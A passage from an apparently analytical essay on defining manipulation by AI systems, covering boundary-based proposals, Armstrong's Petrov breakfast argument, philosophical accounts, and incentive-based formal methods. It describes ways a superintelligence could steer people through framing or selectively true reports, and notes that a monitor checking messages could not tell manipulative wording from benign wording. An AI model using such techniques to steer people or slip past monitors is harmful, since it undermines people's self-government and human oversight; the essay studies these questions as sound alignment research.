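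The formula can miss an intrusion because mutual information depends on what the observer is unsure of. If Irving is certain to set his device to "support", the observer learns nothing from the setting, so the formula gives zero infiltration even though the device still determines what Tonya thinks. To detect the intrusion, we need to know what she would have thought if somebody had switched the device off, and statistics about what actually happens may not answer that causal question. This matters for a superintelligence with a settled plan, but a definition based on interventions, such as switching the device off, could fix the problem.

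### Manipulation as infiltration

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, the pseudonymous writer Chipmonk restates Critch's theory in plainer terms and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. Murder would violate someone's physical boundary, and mind control would violate their informational one. Chipmonk adds in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that people whose mental boundaries are intact are not being manipulated.

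Chipmonk has also proposed defining manipulation as infiltration. A common alternative defines it as intentional and covert influence, such as appeals to people's biases and emotions. Chipmonk objects that almost anything could appeal to somebody's biases, so what counts as covert depends on the audience and on social norms. A definition based on information flow looks more objective.

This definition covers tampering with someone's brain but leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Irving's card settles the suggestible Tonya's opinion just as completely as his device does, but the definition permits it because it involves no infiltration. Influence may cross the boundary through sight and hearing, so any sentence is allowed, however carefully an AI has composed it to produce a particular effect. The definition also allows Irving's nagging, sulking and lies about toxic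 soil, and even a threat at gunpoint, as long as the gunman doesn't fire.

Chipmonk replies that people have the power to resist propaganda, except from someone who could scan a person's brain, predict its future states and work out which message would have the desired effect. Without that ability, Chipmonk thinks, irresistible manipulation is possible in theory but not in practice, like decrypting a message without the key. That may be true of human propagandists, but a superintelligence is by definition much better than people at predicting and persuading, so the exception is the case that matters here.

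A defender could also forbid exfiltration, so that the AI can't read the mind it is trying to influence. This would help against brain scans. But Critch's measure of exfiltration doesn't count what Tonya reveals through her own actions, and the AI might be able to predict her from years of her messages and purchases.

The AI researcher known as davidad, who wants to build boundaries into the safety rules for powerful AI, has a more elaborate test. It uses a simplified model of a person, in which the world affects them only through the usual channels. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse, compared with a model that allows for other channels as well. A reader of Chipmonk's essay asked about seven cases, and davidad gave these answers:

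| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all their food sources | Almost surely not | The AI needs separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
| Not sharing a cure when they are dying | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an effect on them |
| Enclosing their house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
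| Giving them food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | They can refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade they will accept because of an advertisement they just saw | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but does not corrupt it |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works on them in the way that human influence typically does |

Davidad calls the last case a weak point of the boundaries concept. His test compares an influence with what is typical, so it could permit typical advertising, which he considers "already pretty bad". It could also wrongly rule out an honest argument that nobody had thought of before, since such an argument might affect people in an atypical way.

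Davidad therefore wants additional rules against psychological harm, including extreme persuasion. One option is to forbid superhuman AI systems to communicate with people. AIs of roughly human ability would review each action that a superhuman system proposed and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another option is a criterion for deception, which would require a model of people's beliefs. Thus one of the main advocates of using boundaries for AI safety thinks that they need a supplement to deal with persuasion, a topic that boundaries were supposed to let people avoid.

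### The price of isolation

An AI that never communicates with people would leave them in something close to Nesov's closed world, without its help. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, davidad expects that boundary rules could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer. Cancer develops inside the Markov blanket, and treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary.

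Surgeons cross that boundary every day, and Chipmonk answers that the patient has consented. Critch makes a similar allowance for paramecia, single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each one's own decision rule leads it to open up, the exchange crosses a boundary without violating it. This works well for paramecia, but if an AI talks Tonya into an operation, we have to know whether it manipulated her before we can say that her consent permits the surgery.

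Isolation also leaves people exposed to each other. Nesov concedes that a closed world can go badly wrong by itself, and points out that the present danger from AI is "not something beamed in from outer space". People whom one superintelligence had sealed off could build another that disregards their self-government. Protection also depends on where the boundary is. A wall around Tonya's building would keep out meddling strangers but leave her alone with Irving. A boundary around Tonya herself would protect her from his brain device, but only if something enforced it against him.

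Davidad's favourite goal for an AI, at least in early 2023, was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". An AI with this goal would protect people from others, but doing so would require it to interfere in human affairs. To keep people from building a dangerous rival, for example, it would have to decide which research they may do. It would also face conflicts between boundaries. One participant in a discussion of the compilation observed that killing Hitler in 1940 would have violated his boundary, but that many people would call it right. Chipmonk considered minimising the total number of violations, but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

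The same participant described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, and the AI has respected their boundaries throughout. Chipmonk replied that withdrawing support would be theft if the AI had promised it. But an AI can make people depend on it without promising anything, and after that it can't simply withdraw.

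### Petrov's breakfast

A more basic problem is that an AI can't avoid influencing the people it shares a world with. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* with a story about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On 26 September 1983, Petrov received a satellite warning that five nuclear missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. He disobeyed orders by not passing it on. Passing it on could easily have led to a nuclear war.

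Armstrong imagines that Petrov had porridge that morning and would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs. Discovering this afterwards would not make anyone a manipulator, since Petrov had to eat something. But if someone had known it in advance and given him porridge in order to determine his decision, Armstrong would call that manipulation, even though Petrov ate the same breakfast and made the same decision in both cases.

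Petrov might have an AI butler that knows all this when it starts making breakfast. If it serves porridge, he will keep the warning to himself, and if it serves eggs, he will pass the warning on. If it serves nothing, he will go hungry, which will also have effects that a capable enough butler can foresee. None of these options leaves Petrov's decision as it would have been without the butler, because making breakfast is the butler's job.

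The butler could ask Petrov what he would like for breakfast. But it would already know his answer, and Petrov would have no idea that choosing between eggs and porridge would also determine whether he reported the missiles. A reader of the essay suggested that the butler explain how breakfast would affect him, so that he could resist any effect he disapproved of. This is much better than saying nothing, but the reader accepted that there are limits to what an AI could explain to someone far less intelligent. The butler would also know how each possible explanation would affect his decision. If it tossed a coin instead, it would still be choosing to give him an even chance of passing on the warning.

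The argument applies beyond the breakfast example. An AI might know *d*(*a*), the decision a person will make if the AI takes action *a*, where doing nothing counts as an action. If *d*(*a*) is not the same for every available action, the AI also chooses the person's decision when it chooses its action. A less certain AI chooses how probable each decision is. Keeping the AI ignorant would avoid this, but Armstrong thinks it would be foolish to try to constrain an AI by restricting its knowledge. He suggests instead that the AI should know its influence on people's decisions and disregard it when choosing what to do.

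So a powerful AI that lives among people can't avoid influencing them, but that doesn't make all its options equally bad. Serving someone's usual breakfast still seems very different from choosing a breakfast to control them, and an account of manipulation should explain why. The boundary test can't explain the difference, because Petrov sees the porridge, tastes it and is free to refuse it, so the butler passes whatever its reasons were. Davidad's ban on communication wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because serving porridge isn't sending a message.

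Nesov's closed world comes closest to avoiding the argument. An AI that permanently sealed people off would no longer influence them. But it would still have to choose when to close the world and what to leave inside, and it might foresee how history would go in each case.

### Which environments may touch a person

Those who favour boundaries can accept that some influence is unavoidable. Nesov sees the task as saying which environments can come into contact with a particular membrane without corrupting it. This improves on sealing people off because it allows for help and lets one judge a whole environment, such as a library, without ruling on every sentence in it. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggested that people might live in a closed computation that contains only safe things until they have grown up enough to take input from outside. The same commenter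 thought that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses "doesn't help very much", because people don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses there.

"Corrupting" is hard to define. Critch's decision rule suggests one definition, that an environment corrupts Tonya if the rule that used to describe how she decides no longer does. What counts as corruption then depends on how much the rule covers. If it covers the full workings of her brain, even a brilliant swindler doesn't corrupt her, because her brain responds to his words as the rule predicts. If it covers only her present opinions and habits, a good teacher corrupts her as much as the swindler does. To tell the teacher from the swindler, the rule would have to include the ways of changing her mind that she has good reason to trust. Writing that part of the rule requires deciding which influences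 are manipulative, which is the original problem.

Critch describes letting someone change your preferences as opening your boundary, and asks how this ought to work. Rules such as Bayes' theorem can be used to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a belief, but he knows of no comparable rules for preferences. He doesn't want people to keep their boundaries closed, because picking up preferences from those around us helps us cooperate. The cells of an embryo also open channels to one another as they build a body, and Critch hopes that the principles behind this will show when people should open their boundaries, though he does not claim to have solved the problem.

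His requirements for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, have the same gap. The AI must not interfere with a person's perceptions in a way that diminishes their autonomy in deciding whether to correct it. The formal measure leaves perceptions open, so applying this requirement depends on deciding what diminishes autonomy.

Critch's example of an electrician is more promising. Letting an electrician into your home to do repairs doesn't entitle them to hack your thermostat and send emails from your account. Likewise, Tonya could let an AI advise her about parking costs, and the AI would overstep if it used the conversation to make her fond of it. What the AI may do then depends on the purpose for which she consulted it. But good advice about parking costs may well change her vote, and the agreed purpose doesn't settle which changes to her opinions are part of the job.

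One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suspected that no definition of a membrane could work. A narrow definition would leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without piercing their membrane, while under a wide one people would pierce each other's membranes all the time, and only implied consent would separate the acceptable cases from the rest. Another commenter objected that this was not a proof, since a definition nobody had considered might avoid both problems. The objection is fair, but nobody in the discussion offered such a definition.

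## Manipulation as a fault in the way a person is influenced

A butler that serves Petrov his usual breakfast and one that picks a breakfast to control him may serve him the same porridge. Most philosophers who write about manipulation would look for the difference in how the influence works on Petrov, or in how the butler came to choose it. They accept that people constantly influence each other, and they try to say what goes wrong when that influence is manipulative. If they succeeded, an AI could talk to people and help them, and its makers would only have to rule out the manipulative ways of doing so.

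A medical case helps to compare their proposals. Tonya has to decide whether to have an operation that 90 percent of patients survive, and her doctor uses an AI to advise patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent fatality rate. The AI thinks Tonya should have the operation, so it tells her that 90 percent of patients survive. She thinks it over and agrees. If it had told her that 10 percent die, she would have refused.

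### Getting past a person's reason

Manipulation is not rational persuasion, so one natural idea is that it works by bypassing a person's reason altogether. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it. The words "Drink Coke" flash on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and viewers buy a Coke without having thought about it. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much less effective, but if it did work this way, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation.

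But defining manipulation as influence that completely bypasses deliberation would exclude nearly all manipulation. When Irving nags Tonya about the car park or makes her feel guilty, she still weighs up what to do. She deliberates at least to some extent under all ten tactics on the encyclopedia's list.

In a looser version, manipulation is any influence that brings something other than reasons into a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This covers guilt and nagging, but it also seems to cover a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, an appeal to imagine yourself in someone else's place, and a clean shirt at a job interview. The shirt tells an employer almost nothing about what the candidate is usually like, yet few people would call wearing it manipulation. One could widen "reason" so that fitting emotions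 count as responses to reasons, but then someone has to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

In Massimo Renzo's subtler version, the manipulator uses the target's reason against her rather than bypassing it. The manipulator exploits her ability to act for reasons to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This is closer to what it is like to be talked into something. But people have both moral and prudential reasons, and they don't recognise all the reasons they have. The encyclopedia points out that accounts of this kind are hard to assess until somebody says which reasons matter.

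Moti Gorin devised a case, retold in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that poses a problem for the whole family of views. James will inherit a fortune when Jacques dies, and he knows Jacques believes that life would be meaningless if God did not exist. James gives him rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows them, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. James relied on Jacques's reasoning and did nothing to impair it. If this is manipulation, a person can manipulate someone using only good arguments.

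One could argue that James did something wicked but not manipulative, since people can do a lot of harm with facts. But then a rule against manipulation would do little to constrain a superintelligence, which might rarely need bad arguments because it could predict the effects of good ones.

### Influence that people cannot see

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly influences people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if those people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

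Deception is one way to manipulate someone. Somebody who wants their partner to clean the house can pretend that their mother is about to visit. But a manipulator can also stir up desires or guilt, hint that everyone else has already decided, or frame information to favour one reading. Susser and colleagues think digital technology is very well suited to manipulation, because companies collect enough data to find each person's weaknesses and can adjust what that person sees from moment to moment.

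Their account explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them. A person who gives in to a threat knows why at the time, whereas a person who falls for a hidden influence finds out only later, if ever, that they had misunderstood their own motives.

Nagging is the obvious counterexample, because its target can't miss it. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, these people succeed in manipulating only if the target doesn't notice, because a target who notices can take the influence into account. This may be true of some guilt trips, but it isn't true of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone and gets one. Noticing an influence doesn't always help people resist it. Other philosophers require only that manipulators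 hide their intentions, but the teenager's parents know exactly what the teenager wants.

Susser and colleagues also think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. A reply to them, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided, for her own good reasons, to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, at least in the long run, although it would have been better to find another way. So a rule that tells an AI to protect people's autonomy might sometimes give it a reason to manipulate them, and developers who also want to prevent manipulation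 may need a separate rule against it.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, builds on the similarity between manipulating and lying. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards they can fail to meet. A belief fails if it is false, an emotion fails if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention fails if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these standards. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello, giving him a false belief about his wife, groundless suspicions, and a rage that crowds out everything else.

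The account depends on whose standards apply, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that Noggle uses those of the person doing the influencing. This preserves the parallel with lying, since a liar says what they themselves don't believe. A doctor who frightens you about a mole because they sincerely but wrongly think you should be terrified is mistaken but isn't manipulating you. Using the influencer's standards also avoids disputes about what people really ought to feel.

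However, this leaves a large loophole for an AI with strange values. If it sincerely believed that people ought to want whatever suited it, it could remake their desires without manipulating anyone in Noggle's sense. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards, which would close the loophole. But the AI's developers would then need a correct account of which desires and emotions are faulty, and much of the appeal of asking an AI to respect self-government was that they wouldn't need one.

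Defining manipulation as trickery also excludes the nagging teenager. It excludes Irving's sulking too, if he truthfully warns Tonya that he will sulk and she believes him. Some philosophers therefore treat this sort of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

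Most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure. They are right to limit the claim, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Even the narrower claim seems to cover too much. Customers who announce that they will avoid a shop until it pays its staff properly put pressure on the owner, but they aren't obviously manipulating anyone. In 1978, Joel Rudinow dealt with such cases by counting pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. He defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. That covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we have one word for two such different things.

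In his newer "Mistake Account", from 2025, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both lead people to make mistakes. The mistake is a faulty belief or feeling in the case of trickery, and akrasia, or acting against your own better judgement, in the case of pressure. For example, Tonya thinks she should vote to keep the garden, but she votes for the car park to make Irving stop nagging.

But giving in may not always be a mistake. If Tonya cares a little about the garden and a great deal about quiet evenings, she may judge that voting yes is best overall, but Irving has still nagged her into it. In a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, Noggle debates his account with Shlomo Cohen, who doubts that manipulation has a definition of this kind.

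### Disrespect and indifference

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped invent the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, doubts that one definition can cover every case of manipulation. His main proposal, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), is that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In his book *Manipulation*, published the same year, he imagines a beach hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night!" and doesn't mention $90 in compulsory fees. The hotel hasn't said anything false about the price of the room, but a guest who compares it with a $250 hotel nearby will be comparing the wrong numbers.

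His earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* uses slightly different wording, calling an influence manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the same capacity. The difference matters because engaging a capacity isn't the same as respecting it. In one of the book's test cases, a city requires utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out. A household that never opens the letter hasn't reflected on anything, so the policy didn't engage its capacity for choice. But one can argue that the policy respected that capacity by letting people opt out. James, by contrast, fully engaged Jacques's powers of reasoning but didn't respect them.

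The newer wording therefore handles these cases better, but people have to agree about what respect requires before they can apply it. It may also cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. The encyclopedia uses this case against a different account, but it is also a problem for this one, because the arguer shows little respect for her choice yet doesn't seem to be manipulating her.

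Michael Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by means not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. On this account, manipulators may care a great deal about whether a method works, but they are indifferent to whether it shows people why they should do, believe or feel something.

Klenk's strongest example also comes from Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she has worked out that such arguments will win this election. She would have told them scare stories if they had responded better to those. Klenk counts her as a manipulator. He would presumably say the same of James, and of a butler who chose porridge for its effect on Petrov's decision.

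Klenk suggests testing for indifference by comparing the method a person used with the method they would have chosen to reveal reasons. But this test misses the politician's indifference, because someone who wanted to reveal reasons would have used the same arguments. To detect it, one has to ask what she would have said to less rational voters, which requires knowing how she makes her choices, not just what she said.

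The account's main weakness is its breadth. A job candidate usually picks a clean shirt for its effect on the employer, not to reveal a reason for hiring them, so the account would count this choice as manipulation. Klenk admits that his view might classify too much of what generative AI systems do as manipulation.

### Machines without intentions

Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention, and so does Noggle's. An AI system may not have intentions in the relevant sense, and even if it does, it may influence people in ways that nobody planned. In their chapter "Manipulative Machines", Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson developed an account that does not require intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises it.

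They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that users will find interesting. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of all political persuasions far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some users like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this. The users in the second group seem to be victims of manipulation, but no human manipulated them.

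Dropping intention from the definition would, on its own, make it too broad. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At a restaurant he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without going through his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and the others therefore add a condition. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency is part of the reason it exists. The algorithm meets this condition because it recommends the videos partly for their effect on people, whereas the effect on Daniel is no part of why the stranger looks like his former partner.

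This account works well for systems that developers train by trial and error, because training keeps whatever gets results. But it oddly implies that babies' faces manipulate their parents, if babies have big eyes partly because big eyes made adults want to look after them. The account also has the same problem over what "bypass" means, and it seems not to count a machine that learns to steer people with sound arguments as manipulative, though Klenk's definition would.

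### What the accounts imply about Tonya's operation

Applied to the AI that told Tonya about the 90 percent survival rate, the accounts give these answers:

| Account | Did the AI manipulate Tonya? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason completely | No | She thought about the figure before agreeing |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Both wordings contain the same information, but only one would have got her consent |
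| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if the AI can act intentionally | She couldn't easily tell that the wording had swayed her |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Depends on how worried the AI thinks she should be | Her belief was true, but the AI may have tried to make her calmer than it thought the risk warranted |
| Pressure | No | The AI didn't make it unpleasant for her to refuse |
| Disrespect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Probably | The AI took advantage of a quirk in how she deliberates and did not help her to deliberate |
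| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | The AI chose the wording to get her consent |
| Intention-free (Pepp and the others) | Yes, if framing bypasses reason | The AI used the wording because of its effect on patients |

Now suppose the AI uses the same wording for a different reason. Its developers found that patients understand and remember survival rates better than fatality rates, so it always gives survival rates. Tonya hears the same sentence and makes the same decision. On Klenk's account this is no longer manipulation. It also isn't manipulation on the intention-free account or on Susser and colleagues' account, because the AI isn't exploiting a weakness. It still counts as manipulation on the view that all non-rational influence is manipulation. Both AIs say the same thing to Tonya, so a monitor that checks an AI's messages for manipulation couldn't tell them apart.

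In another variation, the AI tells her that it mentioned survival because patients who hear about deaths tend to refuse, and that it thinks she should accept. The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, though the wording may still make her calmer than she would otherwise be.

Some defenders of nudging think the original AI did nothing manipulative either, because it had to use some wording, and even if it had given both figures, it would have had to put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into some passengers, but that doesn't excuse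 knocking his rival off the train.

The story shows that an unavoidable influence can still be wrong if someone exploits it. It offers less guidance on what the AI should do instead. Jones could have tried to stand still, but no wording is equivalent to standing still. The AI could choose its wording for a reason other than the answer it wants from Tonya, such as that patients find it clear. This is roughly what Klenk's account requires. But if the AI also knows how she will answer each wording, it has to ignore that knowledge. Whether such an AI can be built is a question for the formal accounts based on incentives.

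Even if the AI manipulated Tonya, it might have been right to do so. Susser and colleagues allow that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, and Sunstein thinks a doctor may manipulate a patient to protect her from a serious health risk. Hardly anyone would object to an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. These exceptions are reasonable for humans, but an AI that thought it knew best could find one in almost every conversation. An AI that is supposed to leave people in charge of their own lives would therefore need a much stricter rule about manipulating them for their own good.

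### Whether telling the truth is enough

Requiring the AI to be honest would not rule out manipulation that uses only true statements. Honesty would be a simpler requirement, because it is easier to check whether a sentence is true than whether it respects someone's capacity for deliberation, and several of the accounts treat deception as a central kind of manipulation. But the AI told Tonya the truth, and James may have told Jacques nothing that he thought false. In an example from Sunstein, a seller deceives a naive buyer without lying, by saying that a house hasn't needed any repairs for ten years when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months.

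Stuart Armstrong, who invented the story of Petrov's breakfast, argued in 2019 that the problem is more fundamental than misleading truths. An AI may want to manipulate people because it needs them to do something, or because its goals include their states of mind. Even a friendly AI would have a motive to manipulate them, since it would at least want them to be happy rather than miserable. Good intentions therefore can't be relied on to remove the temptation, and the obvious remedy is to forbid manipulation while allowing explanation.

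Armstrong then considers a friendly AI that wants to tell Tonya something important and is much more intelligent than she is. To explain it well, the AI will simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasise whatever helps her to understand, and play down whatever would only confuse her. A clever manipulator does all these things too. Requiring the AI to say only true things doesn't distinguish a good explainer from a manipulator, and neither does requiring it to say everything, because it can still choose the order.

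The only difference Armstrong can find is whether Tonya understands the situation better at the end. He sees two difficulties with using this as a test. Understanding is hard to measure, and developers who reward an AI for producing it are rewarding the AI for bringing about a particular state of mind in her, which is what they were worried about. The test is also based on the result, whereas people normally think of manipulation in terms of the means someone uses.

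He concludes that there is no boundary between explanation and manipulation, although extreme manipulation is clearly different from explanation. So he would ban some of the worst practices and try to give the AI values close to ours, since it would then have less need to manipulate people.

### True reports that lead to a worse choice

The reader whose question had prompted Armstrong's argument thought a definition might well exist, but he pointed out that better understanding isn't enough either. He used a bandit problem, a standard problem from statistics in which someone repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs.

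Suppose a person believes that option A yields 1 on average and option B yields 2. In fact, A yields 1/2 and B yields 2/3. The person overestimates both but ranks them correctly, and so chooses B and gets 2/3.

Now someone gives the person a series of true reports about what B has paid, and none about A. To see how this works, suppose that the reports average 2/3 and that each one carries as much weight as the person's original belief about B. After *n* reports, the person's estimate of B is

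(2 + *n* × 2/3) / (1 + *n*).

After one report the estimate is 4/3. After three it is 1, the same as the estimate for A. After the fourth it is 14/15, so the person switches to A, and further reports bring the estimate closer to 2/3. The person now gets 1/2 instead of 2/3, a loss of 1/6 each time.

Every report was true. The person knows more about B and no less about A, so their picture of the world has improved, but their decision is worse. The reader thought that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation. Noggle's account could explain why, since the reports keep the person's attention on B when the choice depends on comparing B with A.

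The reporter could have avoided the problem by giving as many reports about A as about B. Balance is easy to define with two options, but a patient considering an operation might also want to know about other treatments, the recovery, the surgeon's record and what happens to people who wait. Nobody can tell her everything, and an adviser who knows how she will react to each fact can often get the answer they want by choosing when to stop.

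Another participant in the discussion suggested that the AI should choose facts by their value to the person, meaning how much better a decision the person could expect to make after learning them. But people estimate this value using their own beliefs, and given those beliefs, learning more never makes them expect to decide worse. The person in the example would therefore have been glad to read reports about B, and only someone who already knew the true payoffs could have foreseen the harm. If the AI uses its own superior knowledge instead, it will be picking facts according to the decision they lead to. Usefulness also seems to be the wrong standard in some cases. For example, telling someone a true fact that only makes them sadder isn't useful to them, but it isn't normally manipulation.

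### Teachers and secular schools

One participant thought Armstrong had made understanding sound more mysterious than it is. Teachers try to bring about a particular state of mind, understanding, in their pupils, and it would be strange to call all teachers manipulators. They also measure how well they have done. Another participant suggested that an AI could test understanding by checking how well a person predicts things.

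The reader who gave the bandit example also objected to the inference, arguing that Armstrong had shown that some simple attempts to define manipulation fail, but that it is much harder to show that no definition could succeed. This is a fair criticism of the claim that there is no boundary, but it still leaves developers without one.

Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. He claimed that people have to use some of their values to draw the distinction, not that it is impossible to draw. The participant who had brought up teachers responded that the truth about the world doesn't depend on anyone's values, so there might be a neutral way of sharing it. Armstrong agreed that facts and values are different, but said that they are entangled in people. Learning more about the world tends to make people more individualistic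 and less respectful of traditional practices. He likes these changes and would welcome more, but he understands why people with different values might object.

An examination can show whether pupils understand evolution, with marks that religious parents and secular teachers could agree on, but not whether the school should have spent those hours on scripture, or whether it matters that some pupils stopped going to church. Measuring understanding works once people have agreed on what pupils should understand. An AI that advises people on everything would mostly be choosing what to bring to their attention, and an examination can't show whether it chose well.

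By the end of the exchange, Armstrong thought that explanation could be defined, but he wasn't confident about "explanation with no manipulation". The participant who had defended teachers preferred to list what an AI may do rather than what it may not, just as computer security experts often block everything except approved programs. For Tonya's operation, an approved explanation might give both figures in a fixed order and then ask her to say in her own words how likely she is to die. This would stop the AI from choosing the wording that gets her consent, without anyone having to define manipulation first. It wouldn't settle whether the AI should also have told her about a treatment that doesn't involve surgery.

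## Manipulation as aiming at what a person will think or choose

Stuart Armstrong answered the problem of Petrov's butler by proposing that an AI may know how each option would affect a person's decision but should not count that effect when it chooses. On this view, manipulation is a fault in what the AI optimises for, meaning the outcomes it picks its actions to bring about. An AI manipulates Tonya if it tells her about the 90 percent survival rate to get her to agree, but not if it does so because patients find that figure clear.

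Armstrong described this as a form of indifference and left its exact definition for later. It is hard to define because it is unclear what "not counting" an effect could mean for a machine that works out the consequences of everything it does.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked at how other fields define manipulation and found that the definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each of these causes problems when the manipulator is a machine.

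- An incentive is a feature of the system's situation. If a company rewards a system for clicks, and angry people click more, the system has an incentive to make people angry. It may never have discovered this, though, in which case it isn't manipulating anyone yet.
- Intent would separate the systems that have discovered it from those that haven't, but nobody can look up a machine's intentions, and people disagree about whether it has any.
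- Covertness excludes open nagging. It is also hard to apply to a superintelligence that does everything in full view of people who can't follow what it is doing.
- Harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and someone to judge the difference. A man whom an AI has talked into a conspiracy theory may be grateful to it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes a definition that keeps three of the four. It applies to any system that behaves "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and without their noticing. The words "as if" avoid the question of whether machines have intentions, and they suggest a test. Some contrary patients agree to surgery only after hearing the fatality figure. If the AI switches to that figure for them, and always seems to choose whichever wording gets a patient to agree, it acts as if it were pursuing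 agreement. This pattern could show only across many conversations, so one conversation with Tonya couldn't reveal it.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues still see many gaps in how researchers define and measure manipulation. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

### Cutting the path through the person

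Incentives are the easiest of the four to treat mathematically. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows show what affects what, and use the arrows to identify which parts of the world an agent could have an incentive to control. Under the later version of the rule, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action to that thing and on to its score.

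For an AI that its developers reward for patients' health, the chain in Tonya's case is

wording → Tonya's decision → operation or no operation → Tonya's health → score.

Her decision affects whether the AI reaches its goal, so the AI can gain by controlling it. This is true even if the AI doesn't care about the decision for its own sake and wishes her only good.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to remove this incentive by changing how the AI calculates its score. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy for someone acting deliberately to do damage there. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers might be unable to rank the possible beliefs, or think it wrong to try, so they can't simply reward the AI for producing good ones. Instead, the AI scores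 each action as if the delicate part had turned out the way it would have under some default action. Write *U*(*a*, *z*) for the score when the AI takes action *a* and the delicate part ends up in state *z*, and *z*(*a*) for the state that action *a* leads to. An ordinary AI picks the *a* that gives the highest

*U*(*a*, *z*(*a*)),

while an AI with a path-specific objective picks the *a* that gives the highest

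*U*(*a*, *z*(*d*)),

where *d* is the default. Since *z*(*d*) is the same whatever the AI does, it gains nothing by changing *z*.

Suppose that in Tonya's case the AI scores 10 if she has the operation and 4 if she doesn't, plus 1 if she understands the odds well. She will agree only if she hears the survival figure alone, and she will understand the odds well only if she hears both figures. The default is to give the fatality figure alone, and she would then refuse.

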